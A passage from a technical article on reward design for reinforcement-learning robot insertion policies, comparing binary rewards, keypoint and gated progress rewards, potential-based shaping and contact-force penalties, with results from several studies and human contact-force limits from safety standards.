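where s is 1 when the part comes within 1 mm of its assembled position and 0 otherwise. The rest is a control cost on the action a, the joint speeds q̇ and the joint torques τ, with the same small weight c for every task. An episode ends on success, when time runs out, or when a joint exceeds its speed or torque limit.

For each starting state i, the program tracks the recent success rate p_i and picks that state with probability proportional to

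ε + √(p_i(1 − p_i))

The small constant ε gives every start some chance of selection. At first every recorded success rate is zero, so the program draws all starts equally often. As the policy begins to succeed from nearly finished assemblies, their weights rise. Ignoring ε, the program draws a start that the policy solves half the time five times as often as one it solves 1% of the time.

To test whether guidance would help, the researchers added two dense terms, one for bringing the hand close to the part and one for turning the part towards its final orientation. For each reward, they also trained 20 policies, one per task. The first two rows of the table give success during training, and the last two come from a separate evaluation with a 15-second limit.

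| Training | Binary reward | With dense terms |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy, 64,000 simulations | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| Twenty separate policies, 64,000 simulations each | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| One shared policy, 256,000 simulations | 97.4% | 77.4% |
| One shared policy, 256,000 simulations, starts drawn uniformly | 84.3% | 34.3% |

The shared policy's lead over the separate ones comes almost entirely from three tasks. The separate binary-reward policies succeeded at most 0.3% of the time with the 4 mm nut, the 4 mm peg and the 4 mm rod, mainly because they couldn't reliably pick up such small parts. On the other 17 tasks they must have averaged about 96%. The shared policy seems to have learned skills from larger parts that it could reuse on the small ones. It also took far less compute, at 410 GPU-hours against about 16,100 for all 20 separate policies.

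Dense terms helped a policy trained only on the 4 mm nut, which reached 45% with them but made almost no progress with the binary reward alone. The results therefore show only that these particular terms worked badly when one policy had to learn all 20 tasks, and that the damage shrank with scale. The shared policy trained with dense terms trailed the one trained on the binary reward alone by 80 points with 64,000 simulations and by 20 points with 256,000, although the two figures come from different measurements.

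Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dense terms may favour different partial solutions for different shapes. Hovering may also be part of the explanation. Each term had a weight of 0.01, and the policy acted 25 times a second. If each term can reach 1, as similar terms do in Yin and colleagues' reward, a robot that holds an aligned part for 15 seconds collects up to 375 × 0.02 = 7.5 points before discounting. Finishing adds only 1 point and ends the episode. But the separate policies had the same incentive and still averaged 78.3%, so hovering can't be the full explanation.

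The comparison covers only one kind of dense reward, with one set of weights. It doesn't include potential-based shaping, which would remove the incentive to hover. In earlier work, Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried only a narrow family of formulas. They found that none of their simple distance-based rewards worked, and that some policies learned not to touch the box.

The researchers also trained policies to fit several parts in one episode, with no reward until all of them were in place at the same time. Success fell from 99% with one part to 84% with ten. If the parts were independent, 84% would mean about 98.3% per part, close to the single-part rate, so the longer task added little difficulty beyond the extra chances to fail. The success test is also stricter here, because a robot with one gripper can't hold ten parts at once, so most must stay in place unaided. Nobody specified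 the order, and in one run the robot moved a USB connector closer, fitted an 8 mm rod, and then came back to insert the connector.

All of these results come from simulation. *A Balanced Data Diet*, which used similar starts and sampling, gives some idea of how such policies may perform on hardware. Its camera-based policies succeeded in 89% to 96% of simulated trials on three tasks. On a real arm, they fitted a gear in 47 of 50 trials, a rod in 30 of 49 and a nut in 18 of 48.

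### What a binary reward leaves open

AlphaNIST's binary reward gives 1 point whether the peg slides in gently or the robot hammers it in. Part of its appeal is that it lets the policy find its own method. When the robot had picked up the 8 mm peg by the middle, the policy learned to drop it and regrasp it near one end, leaving enough exposed to insert. It turned the 4 mm nut by tapping it repeatedly on one side.

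Some of these tricks may not work outside the simulator. Yin and colleagues found that policies that dropped a peg above the hole and caught it again worked in simulation but were prone to fail on the real robot. *A Balanced Data Diet* reports that policies with a clean grasp and a direct insertion transferred better than ones that exploited the simulator's contact physics.

Zhang and colleagues included the control cost to encourage smoother movements that use less effort. It has to be small, particularly early in training, because a policy that rarely succeeds can score higher by not moving, just as it can learn to avoid the rim if the contact penalty is large. Vastola and colleagues found the same problem in their model, where penalizing effort could create a second stable solution that they call quitting. Starting near the goal helps the expected reward outweigh the control cost, because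 an attempt that succeeds half the time earns 0.5 points on average.

The control cost is also a poor substitute for a penalty on contact force. Joint torque rises when the arm presses on something, but it also rises when the arm accelerates. And because the cost adds up over time, it can be lower for a short, hard shove than for a longer, gentler one. Suppose torque is proportional to contact force. Pressing at 10 N for two seconds takes 50 steps and gives a control cost of 50 × 10² = 5,000 units. Pressing at 40 N for two steps gives a lower cost, 2 × 40² = 3,200, but is far more likely to damage the peg.

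An engineer could add force to the success test by counting an insertion only if the peak force stayed below a threshold. Gentle and violent insertions would then no longer earn the same reward, but success would become rarer. If only one early insertion in five were gentle enough, the odds of success would fall from one in 8,000 to one in 40,000. The threshold also has to suit the part. Noseworthy and colleagues point out that earlier work often used fixed limits as high as 40 N, mainly to prevent damage, although small parts can slip in the gripper at much lower forces.

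## Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Some projects can't start their robots close to completing the task, and some train on too few robots to wait for rare successes. These projects need a reward for progress that doesn't also reward the robot for setting the peg down beside the hole or hovering above it.

### Distances and keypoints

The plainest measure of progress is the distance from the peg to its final position. But the peg also has an orientation, so the engineer has to decide how many degrees of tilt count as much as a millimetre of distance. Keypoints remove that decision. The program picks K points on the peg, works out where the same points would be if the peg were fully inserted, and averages the gaps:

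d = (1/K) Σₖ ‖pₖ − pₖ*‖

Here pₖ is the current position of a point and pₖ* is its position in the finished assembly. Tilting or shifting the peg moves the points away from these final positions, so one number measures both errors.

The choice of points matters a good deal. If they all lie on the peg's axis, d doesn't change when a rectangular peg turns about that axis and no longer fits. If some lie off the axis, a turned peg scores worse, even if it is round and fits at any angle. Tang and colleagues compared the two arrangements in simulation, with clearances close to that of the 8 mm peg. With four points on the axis, their policies got the peg at least partly in on 64.4% of trials but completed only 15.4% of insertions. With 13 points spread over three axes, they completed 54.2%.

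Their own reward reached 88.6%. It is the negative logarithm of the average distance from 1,000 points on the part's surface to the surface the part would have in its finished position. The reward therefore depends on how a rectangular peg is turned about its axis, but not on how a round one is. The logarithm probably helps too, because halving the distance adds the same amount to the reward whether the peg has 20 mm left to go or 2 mm.

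### Why distance misleads at a tight hole

The peg has to be centred before it can go down, but a keypoint reward pays for both kinds of movement at once. When the peg is upright, the keypoint distance reduces to

d = √(d_xy² + d_z²)

where d_xy is the sideways error and d_z the remaining depth. Take the 8 mm peg resting on the rim, 24 mm above its final position and 2 mm off centre. Centring it shortens d by only 0.08 mm. Moving it down by 1 mm would shorten d by 1.00 mm, twelve times as much, so the reward favours pushing down onto solid metal.

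The same formula explains why a policy might set the peg down beside the hole. Suppose the socket is narrow enough for the peg to stand next to it, 20 mm from the centre of the hole. At full depth, that peg has a d of 20 mm. A peg centred at the rim has a d of 24 mm, so it scores lower even though it only needs to move straight down.

A keypoint reward can still work when the clearance is larger. FORGE used one, with added bonuses, on the 8 mm peg. With 0.5 mm of clearance, a policy that presses the peg against the rim and slides it around will sometimes insert it by accident, and can learn from those successes. Such successes are presumably much rarer at 0.1 mm.

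Some projects adjust the keypoint reward to discourage particular mistakes. *HydroShear* (2026), which trains insertion policies with simulated touch sensing, changes the weight on the keypoint term when the peg is off centre, because the policy could otherwise approach the socket from the side. In *RDA* (2026), a software agent writes and revises the rewards. It found the robot hovering near a charger socket with its closeness rewards already at their maximum, so it added a requirement for gentle contact at the opening.

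### A reward that waits for alignment

*InsertAnything* makes depth count for less until the peg is aligned. It measures the sideways error d_xy, the remaining depth d_z and the angle d_R by which the peg must still turn about its axis. Each error goes through the same bell-shaped function:

r_i = 1 / (e^(k_i d_i) + b_i + e^(−k_i d_i))

This is highest when the error is zero. The constant k_i sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows, and b_i sets the height of the peak. Two gates then multiply the depth reward:

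m_xy = e^(−κ d_xy)

m_R = 1 if d_R < ε_R, and 0 otherwise

The full reward for one step is

r = w_xy r_xy + w_R r_R + w_z m_xy m_R r_z − λ_a‖a‖ − λ_Δ‖a − a′‖ + w_e I_eng + w_h I_half + w_s I_succ

The rewards for sideways position and angle apply throughout, so the policy keeps correcting the peg's alignment on the way down. The subtracted terms penalize a large action a and an abrupt change from the previous action a′. Each indicator I is 1 while the peg is roughly aligned and past a certain depth, and 0 otherwise. At the three depths, the peg still has 90%, 55% and 4% of the socket's height left to descend. The bonuses add up as the peg goes deeper, and the policy receives them again at every step.

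For a hexagonal peg, the researchers weighted the three error rewards at 2.5 and the depth bonuses at 1. The angle gate opens at 1°. With κ at 100 per metre, the sideways gate passes 37% of the depth reward when the peg is 10 mm off centre, 82% at 2 mm and 95% at 0.5 mm. A round peg needs neither the angle reward nor the angle gate.

With these settings, moving the 8 mm peg on the rim 2 mm towards the centre raises the reward by about 0.10 per step, while moving it down by 1 mm would raise it by about 0.015. Centring therefore raises the reward about seven times as much as moving down, whereas with the plain distance reward, moving down raised it twelve times as much as centring. Nearly all of the gain from centring comes from the gate, because the sideways reward is almost flat so close to the centre and adds less than 0.002. The peg standing beside the socket now receives 0.60 per step,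 compared with 1.17 for one centred at the rim.

The robot still earns some reward for waiting at the rim. Insertion is worthwhile because the robot earns much more once the peg is seated, about 4.5 points per step until the episode ends.

### What the reward contributed and what force sensing contributed

The researchers compared the gated reward with a keypoint reward on a simulated hexagonal peg with 0.1 mm of clearance, training each version three times. The keypoint version had its own angle reward and angle gate, with comparable penalties and bonuses, so the two rewards differed mainly in how they treated sideways position and depth. One keypoint policy aimed for the bottom of the hole throughout training. Another followed a two-stage curriculum, aiming 20 mm above the bottom for the first half of training and at the bottom for the second. They then repeated the experiment without giving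 the policies force readings. The table shows success rates at the end of training.

| Reward | With force readings | Without force readings |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoint, aimed at the bottom | near 0% | 0% |
| Keypoint, two-stage curriculum | 96.5% | 45.9% |
| Gated, aimed at the bottom | 98.2% | 70.8% |

With force readings, the gated reward beats the curriculum by 1.7 points, too little to mean much with three training runs each. Its advantage there is that nobody has to design the stages. Without force readings, the gap grows to 25 points. Force readings add 27 points with the gated reward and 51 with the curriculum, but they don't help with the keypoint reward aimed at the bottom of the hole. The policy apparently needs a reward that leads it into the hole before it can learn to use the readings.

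The geometry is consistent with the curriculum's success. For the 8 mm peg, a target raised by 20 mm would be only 4 mm below the rim. Centring a peg that is 2 mm off would then shorten the keypoint distance by 0.47 mm instead of 0.08 mm.

A curriculum can also lower the success rate. When Tang and colleagues started with the peg partly inserted and raised its starting height in stages, the success rate was 32.4%, compared with 66.8% without a curriculum. They reached 88.6% by drawing starting heights from the whole range in every stage and gradually raising only the lower limit.

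Other training choices also matter. On a square peg with 0.02 mm of clearance, *InsertAnything* kept the gated reward and the force readings but varied how the policy handled them. Smoothing the force signal and stopping it from directly changing how randomly the policy explored raised success from 34.8% in the basic version to 84.2%.

The trials on a real arm compared policies with and without force readings. They included no keypoint policy, so they don't show whether the gated reward has an advantage over keypoints. At 0.02 mm of clearance, the policies with force readings inserted 75 of 80 pegs, and those without inserted 45 of 80. The round peg went in 20 out of 20 times with force readings and 15 without, and an L-shaped peg went in 18 out of 20 times with them and 6 without.

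In another test, the policies had to insert the hexagonal peg using a hole position that was wrong by up to 3 mm.

| Error in hole position | Force readings | Insertions | Mean peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 mm | Yes | 38 of 45 | 2.65 N |
| 0–3 mm | No | 31 of 45 | 3.08 N |
| 2–3 mm | Yes | 11 of 15 | 2.71 N |
| 2–3 mm | No | 7 of 15 | 3.25 N |

The difference in success is only suggestive with so few trials. The forces were lower even though the gated reward contains no force term. Pressing on the rim delays insertion, and a policy that can detect the contact can move sideways instead.

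As in FORGE, the arm's settings also helped keep forces low. In simulation, its stiffness was at most 300 newtons per metre, and each command could place the target at most 20 mm from the hand along each axis. These limits capped the commanded spring force at 6 N along each axis.

### Paying for changes in progress

The gated reward makes insertion the best choice only because its numbers are well chosen, so the engineer must recheck them after changing a bonus, a penalty or the rule for ending an episode. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping, a particular form of progress reward, never changes which policy is best.

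Their method penalises lost progress as well as rewarding gains. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent on a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Similarly, a robot rewarded for lowering a peg but not penalised for raising it could repeatedly raise and lower the peg above the hole.

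Let Φ(s) be a number that describes how promising state s is, called its potential. It might be 0 when the peg is far from the hole and 0.9 when it is centred at the rim. Shaping adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1})]

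Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum therefore telescopes to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy can't affect Φ(s₀), because the starting state is fixed before the policy acts. But the policy can affect Φ(s_N), the potential of the episode's final state, as Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The program must therefore count the final potential as zero. Every policy's return from a given start then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the shaped reward is equivalent to the original. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping term changes the best policy in at least some tasks.

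In the earlier hovering example, with no discounting, the robot got 180 points for waiting and 55 for inserting the peg at step 50. If shaping replaces the closeness reward and the bonus of 10 stays, the robot gets −0.9 for waiting and 9.1 for inserting the peg.

However, a poor measure of progress still guides learning poorly. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if each state's potential equalled the return that the best policy would obtain from there. Keypoint distance is far from this, since the peg scores better beside the socket than centred at the rim. With keypoint distance as the potential, insertion would remain the best policy, but a robot in training would still receive reward for moving beside the socket and might take a long time to learn better. A gated measure should make a better potential, although *InsertAnything* adds its gated terms directly to the reward at every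 step.

### Why the discount factor belongs in the formula

A simpler reward would drop γ and pay for the plain change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). *Leveraging Procedural Generation for Learning Autonomous Peg-in-Hole Assembly in Space* (2024) uses a reward of this kind, which pays up to 1 point in total for bringing the peg closer and takes points away when it moves back. Bobbing up and down no longer pays. But when later rewards count for less, the sum doesn't telescope. It comes to

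−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᴺ⁻²Φ(s_{N−1})] + γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N)

The middle part is a reward for closeness to the goal at every step, multiplied by 1 − γ. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same result for an endless episode and conclude that it can reward stagnation. A robot may stay near the goal if trying to finish could undo some of its progress.

Suppose the peg is at progress 0.9 and the robot can either wait or make a single attempt at insertion. Half the time the attempt succeeds and progress reaches 1. Otherwise the peg jams, progress falls to 0.4 and the episode ends. If plain differences are the whole reward, the attempt is worth

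0.5 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.2

Waiting is worth 0, so the robot waits.

Now suppose the robot earns 1 point for completion plus the shaping term, with the potential set to zero when the episode ends. The attempt ends the episode whether it succeeds or fails, so its shaping term is γ × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The attempt is therefore worth

0.5 × 1 − 0.9 = −0.4

Each step of waiting earns γ × 0.9 − 0.9, or −0.9(1 − γ). With γ below 1, the discounted total for waiting forever is −0.9. The attempt is better than waiting by 0.5, as it is with the completion reward alone, where the attempt is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.

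This comparison is a little unfair to plain differences, because only the shaped reward includes a point for completion. If plain differences include that point too, the attempt is worth 0.3 and the robot attempts the task. But they still distort the choice when success is less likely. The last column of the table gives the chance of success above which an attempt is worth more than waiting forever.

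| Reward | Attempt | Wait forever | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 0.5 | 0 | above 0% |
| Plain differences only | −0.2 | 0 | above 83% |
| Completion and plain differences | 0.3 | 0 | above 31% |
| Completion and shaping | −0.4 | −0.9 | above 0% |

A policy early in training fails most of its attempts, so it could easily fall below the 31% threshold and stop attempting the task. When Tan and colleagues removed the shaping formula, robots stayed in nearly finished states, and average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%.

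### What the guarantee requires

The program has to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, including in failure. Otherwise, a failed attempt in the example earns 0.4γ − 0.9 while waiting forever earns −0.9, so the robot would score higher by jamming the peg than by waiting.

Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one that earns 100 points and one that earns nothing. If the worthless ending has a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10, the best policy is to take the worthless ending whenever the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.1. Running out of time also counts as an ending, so unless the potential is reset to zero at the time limit, a robot that hovers near the goal until then keeps the credit for being close.

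With the reset, the rewards can look strange. A robot that inserts the peg from progress 0.9 receives 1 point for completion and loses 0.9 through shaping, so the total reward for the successful step is only 0.1. If the potentials were ten times larger, the total would be −8. The best policy would not change, but the learner would have to detect the 0.5-point advantage of trying among much larger rewards, so it makes sense to keep the potentials on a similar scale to the completion reward.

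The success test must also be correct, because shaping preserves whatever goal the completion reward sets. If the test accepts a peg that has jammed partway, jamming it there can remain the best policy. In Tan and colleagues' system, a single trained model estimates progress from camera images, and the program declares success when the estimate reaches 0.95. If the model overestimates progress when the peg is badly seated, it both guides the robot to that state and rewards it for getting there.

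Shaping also keeps a force penalty's intended weight relative to completion, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. A reward given at every step can change that weight. With the gated reward and the settings above, a robot that spends ten fewer steps waiting at the rim before seating the peg gains about 33 points before discounting, which could outweigh a considerable penalty for pressing harder.

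### When a binary reward is enough

The results from *InsertAnything* and AlphaNIST do not necessarily conflict, because their dense rewards measured different things. In AlphaNIST, a binary reward beat a dense one whose terms for reaching and turning the part did not measure whether it was over its hole or how far in it was. *InsertAnything* compared two rewards that both measured the peg's position relative to the hole, and it did not test a binary reward.

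*InsertAnything* also did without the nearly finished assemblies that AlphaNIST used as starting states. The peg started in the gripper, outside the hole, so the reward had to guide the policy to insert it. *InsertAnything* trained a separate policy for each shape, so the reward's settings had to suit only one kind of part at a time, not 20.

AlphaNIST's binary reward outperformed the dense terms even with relatively little simulation. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of simulated robots from about 1,000 to 4,000, success with the binary reward rose from 38.6% to 78.9%, while success with the dense terms stayed at about 12%.

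For the 8 mm peg, the binary reward is probably the better one to try first if the simulator can start episodes with the peg partway down the hole, since it has fewer numbers to get wrong. Without such starts, a gated measure of progress seems better, and using it as a potential would remove the reward for hovering. Neither experiment used potential-based shaping, so it isn't clear how quickly a policy would learn with it at a clearance of 0.1 mm.

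## Putting a price on contact force

A reward for progress discourages hard pressing only when pressing slows the insertion, as it apparently did in *InsertAnything*. An engineer who wants low forces for their own sake usually adds a penalty that subtracts reward according to how hard the parts press together. Training still favours a hard push if it gains more reward than the penalty removes.

### What to charge for

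The simplest penalty charges for all contact force:

−β‖F‖

Here ‖F‖ is the size of the contact force and β is the penalty's weight, in points per newton at each step. The robot has to touch the rim to find the hole, so a penalty on all force also penalizes this necessary contact. On a real robot, FORGE's successful peg insertions took 2.8 seconds on average, with a mean force of 5.5 N. At 15 steps a second and a weight of 0.2, the penalty for one such insertion would total about 46 points, so a policy could easily learn to stay away from the socket.

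Noseworthy and colleagues therefore charge only for force above a threshold F_th:

−β max(0, ‖F‖ − F_th)

With a threshold of 7.5 N, searching the rim at 5 N incurs no penalty, while pressing at 12 N incurs a penalty of 4.5β per step. Because the penalty is proportional to the excess force, 15 steps at 12 N add up to the same penalty as a single step at 75 N, although the single step is far more likely to break something. Squaring the excess would make the penalty for the 75 N step 15 times the total for the longer push.

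Some rewards penalize energy use or jerk instead. Mechanical power is force times speed, so sliding a peg at 10 mm per second against 12 N of resistance takes 0.12 watts. Pushing on a jammed peg takes none, however hard the arm presses, because the peg doesn't move. An energy penalty therefore discourages fast collisions but not a steady push on a stuck part. A jerk penalty doesn't discourage a steady push either, because jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a steady push has none. AlphaNIST's control penalty does respond to a steady push, but it also responds to harmless acceleration.

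### When pressing hard pays

Suppose a completed insertion is worth 50 points over the rest of the episode. The peg is resting on the rim, and pressing at 12 N for one second would raise the chance of insertion from 60% to 80%. The push is then worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. Against a threshold of 7.5 N it costs

β × 4.5 × 15 = 67.5β

so it pays whenever β is below about 0.15.

| Weight β | Cost of the push | Rise in success needed to pay for it | Worth pressing? |
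|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.4 points | 3 percentage points | Yes |
| 0.05 | 3.4 points | 7 percentage points | Yes |
| 0.2 | 13.5 points | 27 percentage points | No |
| 1 | 67.5 points | impossible | No |

The result also depends on how long the push lasts and on the reward for success. If half a second of pressing worked just as well, the penalty at a weight of 0.2 would be 6.75 points, and pressing would be worthwhile again. Doubling the reward for success to 20 points would also make pressing worthwhile, even with the full 13.5-point penalty.

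### Why one weight does not suit every part

The loose peg in this example needs a weight β above 0.15. A snap-fit connector, whose clips must bend before it closes, may need a lower one. Suppose closing the connector takes 15 N for half a second, or about eight steps, and one hard push in ten succeeds early in training. A hard push then earns 5 points on average and incurs a penalty of 7.5 × 8 × β = 60β, so the policy will learn to avoid hard pushes if β is above 0.08.

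Threading a nut takes less force but more time. FORGE took about 11 seconds, or 170 steps, to do it on the real robot. If a policy in training spends that long just 1 N above the threshold and succeeds one time in ten, the attempt is worthwhile only if the penalty weight is below 0.03. Noseworthy and colleagues used 0.2 for the peg and 0.05 for the nut and a gear. Episode length may explain part of the difference, since they allowed 10 seconds for the peg, 20 for the gear and 30 for the nut.

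Changing the threshold is usually easier than changing the weight. With a threshold of 20 N, the 15 N push on the connector incurs no penalty, whatever the weight. The threshold is also in newtons, so an engineer can compare it with a force measurement.

### FORGE's adjustable threshold

In FORGE, the force threshold is both part of the reward and an input to the policy. Each training episode used a threshold between 5 and 10 N, so a single policy learned to behave differently at different thresholds. An engineer can then change the threshold on the real robot without retraining.

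To stay within the threshold, the policy has to respond to the forces it senses. Noseworthy and colleagues varied the arm's stiffness between 400 and 800 newtons per metre without telling the policy the value. A target 20 mm away commands 8 N at the lowest stiffness and 16 N at the highest, so no fixed sequence of targets works for both. To imitate joint friction, they also cancelled up to 5 N of the commanded force, and they varied the friction between the parts.

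The main comparison on a real robot used 855 trials, with 45 for each combination of task and method. The table leaves out some variants. Peak force here is the highest force in each trial, averaged across trials.

| Task | Method | Success | Mean force | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm peg | FORGE | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
| | No penalty, low stiffness | 64% | 6.9 N | 11.9 N |
| | No penalty, medium stiffness | 71% | 10.7 N | 16.6 N |
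| | IndustReal | 82% | 9.5 N | 21.2 N |
| Gear | FORGE | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N |
| | No penalty, low stiffness | 82% | 6.5 N | 11.0 N |
| | No penalty, medium stiffness | 73% | 9.5 N | 15.7 N |
| | IndustReal | 87% | 9.8 N | 20.5 N |
| 16 mm nut | FORGE | 69% | 7.8 N | 14.5 N |
| | IndustReal | 36% | 12.6 N | 22.3 N |

A soft arm kept peak forces low without a penalty, but it succeeded less often than FORGE. At the medium stiffness FORGE used, the penalty was associated with a rise in success from 71% to 84% for the peg, which could be chance, and from 73% to 98% for the gear, which almost certainly wasn't. The penalty probably helps because hard contact makes a part slip, and the policy isn't told where in the gripper the part is. Without the penalty, the nut always slipped out, so there are no results for it.

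The penalty did not cap the force. FORGE's average peak forces were 12.8 to 15.1 N, above the highest threshold used in training. Noseworthy and colleagues tested whether the policy kept to a 7.5 N threshold at five stiffness settings by comparing the threshold with the mean force in each trial. The mean stayed low at every setting, but a part that breaks at 12 N would still be at risk from the peaks.

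Force readings mattered most for the nut, where success fell to 40% without them. Randomising the dynamics affected success less in the main comparison, but policies trained without it were less consistent when the stiffness changed.

IndustReal's higher forces come largely from its controller. According to Noseworthy and colleagues, the arm could apply at most 3 N in simulation, so a policy had little chance to learn about excessive force. The original real-robot settings allowed 15 N or more. Tang and colleagues reported success rates of 82% to 99% for the original system in simulation. For the version in the table, Noseworthy and colleagues reduced the policy's decisions from 60 a second to 15 and trained it with larger position errors. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026) adopted all three of FORGE's tasks unchanged as a test.

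### Knowing when to stop

A robot that keeps pushing after the part is seated adds force for no benefit. FORGE policies therefore also output a number a between 0 and 1 that predicts whether the task has succeeded, and training adds the term

−|a − y|

where y is 1 after success and 0 otherwise. If the chance of success is q, predicting a costs q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a on average. This is lowest at a = 1 whenever q is above one half, so training pushes the policy towards a yes-or-no verdict, and an output of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance. A squared error would instead be lowest at a = q.

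On the real peg, every predicted success was correct, and the robot stopped an average of 2.2 seconds after insertion, compared with 6.6 seconds under IndustReal's fixed running time. For the nut, 26% of the predicted successes were wrong. Without force readings, 41% of the predictions for the peg were wrong, which suggests that the policy relied partly on force to detect when the peg was seated.

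Success prediction also lets the robot find a suitable threshold by itself. Noseworthy and colleagues tested this on a snap-fit buckle that needs 15 N to close. The robot started with a threshold of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each attempt in which it did not detect success. The buckle closed in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt, when the threshold was 17.5 N. In two trials, the policy failed to detect that the buckle had closed.

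These trials all began from nearly the same position. When the researchers varied the starting position and used a high threshold throughout, only 6 of 10 insertions succeeded, because the buckle slipped in the gripper. The robot needs to be gentle while it aligns the buckle and can push hard only afterwards. An engineer could use a low threshold before alignment and a high one after it, but if the system mistakenly detected alignment, it would allow the most force while the buckle was still crooked.

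### A policy that yields to contact

FORGE's rewards for progress can conflict with its force penalty. Nguyen and colleagues (October 2026) reduce this conflict by training a separate "reflex" policy that sits between the insertion policy and the joint controller and adjusts the arm's targets 50 times a second. It has no force sensor and instead receives the last half second of joint positions and of the gaps between the joints and their targets, which grow when something blocks the arm.

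The reflex learned from three simulated contacts: a spring that pulls the hand towards a point, a plane that pushes it back, and a rail that holds it to a line, roughly as a hole guides a peg. When a command would cause too much force, the program replaces it, for scoring purposes, with the nearest position x at which

k δ(x) ≤ F_th

where k is the stiffness of the simulated contact and δ(x) how far it is stretched or compressed. If the command lies 50 mm inside a plane with a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre, reaching it would take 20 N. With a threshold of 10 N, the reward favours a position only 25 mm inside, and pressing further lowers the position reward as well as incurring a force penalty.

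Two force terms complete the reward. The first subtracts 0.02 points for each newton of difference from the force expected at the commanded position, capped at 1 N below the threshold. The second subtracts another 0.02 points for each newton above the threshold.

The researchers then trained two insertion policies, one on top of the reflex and one on top of a conventional position controller. Each row below covers 50 real insertions of a 12 mm peg per method and lists the reflex first, then the conventional controller.

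| Clearance | Error in hole position | Success | Mean force | Highest force in any trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 0 mm | 100% / 96% | 4.8 / 8.9 N | 21 / 28 N |
| 0.1 mm | 9 mm | 84% / 52% | 6.5 / 11.2 N | 27 / 48 N |
| 0.02 mm | 0 mm | 58% / 22% | 7.4 / 18.9 N | 34 / 54 N |
| 0.02 mm | 2 mm | 56% / 18% | 7.6 / 17.4 N | 33 / 74 N |

The reflex did better on every measure, but its highest force was more than twice the 10 N threshold in each row. Both methods used the same soft joint controller, so the comparison doesn't show how the reflex would do against a well-tuned impedance controller. Nguyen and colleagues tested an impedance controller in simulation with FORGE's stiffness settings, and it inserted only 10% of pegs at 0.02 mm. They caution that those settings were probably too stiff for the task.

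In another experiment, a two-armed robot had to lift a 1 kg box while following commands that placed each hand up to 17.5 cm inside the box. With the reflex, the robot lifted the box at every depth tested, and in simulation its palms never pressed harder than the 2 N threshold. With the conventional controller, it shook violently at the greatest depth and failed.

However, the box had latches that rested on the hands. If friction alone had to hold the box, each palm would have to press with about 5 N even at a friction coefficient of 1, so a policy that kept to 2 N would drop it. A force threshold can therefore be unsafe if it is too low, as well as if it is too high.

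### Charging for energy

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, combine a penalty on excessive power with a limit on the commands themselves. Their policy adjusts a whole smooth trajectory instead of choosing a new velocity at every step. A program then multiplies each command by

min(1, P_max / p, E / (p Δt))

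where p is the power the command would use, P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left in a fixed budget and Δt is the length of a step. A command that would use twice the permitted power is cut in half. When the budget is empty, the factor is zero. The scaling is a limit enforced outside the reward, while the penalty teaches the policy not to rely on it.

They tested the method on a real arm that had to slide a plastic cylinder through a metre-long maze by touch, after training only in straight corridors. The comparison policy chose a velocity at each step under the same power limit.

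| Measure | Smooth trajectories | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 89% | 60% |
| Force exceeded 5% of the time | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Typical jerk | 1.85 m/s³ | 2.70 m/s³ |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Progress within the time limit | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Both policies had the energy budget, so these differences show the benefit of smooth trajectories. The evidence for the budget itself comes from simulated box pushing, where Huang and colleagues compared policies trained with and without it and found that it reduced bursts of force during exploration. The budget did not eliminate excess power on the real arm, and they note that a fixed budget can be too cautious.

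### Where a part's force limit comes from

The manufacturer's data sheet for a connector often gives the insertion force, and Noseworthy and colleagues recommend a threshold above it. But the insertion force doesn't indicate how much force the part can withstand. An engineer can measure that by pressing sample parts until they break, then set the limit below the force that broke the weakest one.

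The margin also has to allow for overshoot. In *FORGE-plus*, Rah and Oh (2026) simulated plastic gears whose breaking forces averaged 38 N but were sometimes as low as 20 N. They limited the commanded force to about 10 N, but contact forces briefly reached 15 to 25 N because a moving arm can hit a part with more force than its controller commands. When they set the command limit just below each gear's breaking force, half of the fragile gears broke.

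FORGE's automatic tuning is risky for fragile parts because the robot responds to failure by pressing harder. Rah and Oh instead had a language model set a force limit from the part's name, material and shape before the attempt, and did not let it raise the limit afterwards. They compared this with a robot that pressed harder after each failure. When a gear had slipped and tilted in the grip, pressing harder broke 96% of the fragile gears with one gripper and never succeeded with the other.

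### Where the limits for people come from

Limits for contact with people come from safety standards. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, took over a table of limits that Germany's accident insurers reproduce in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). For sustained contact, such as a hand trapped against a table, it gives these values:

| Body region | Force | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
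| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
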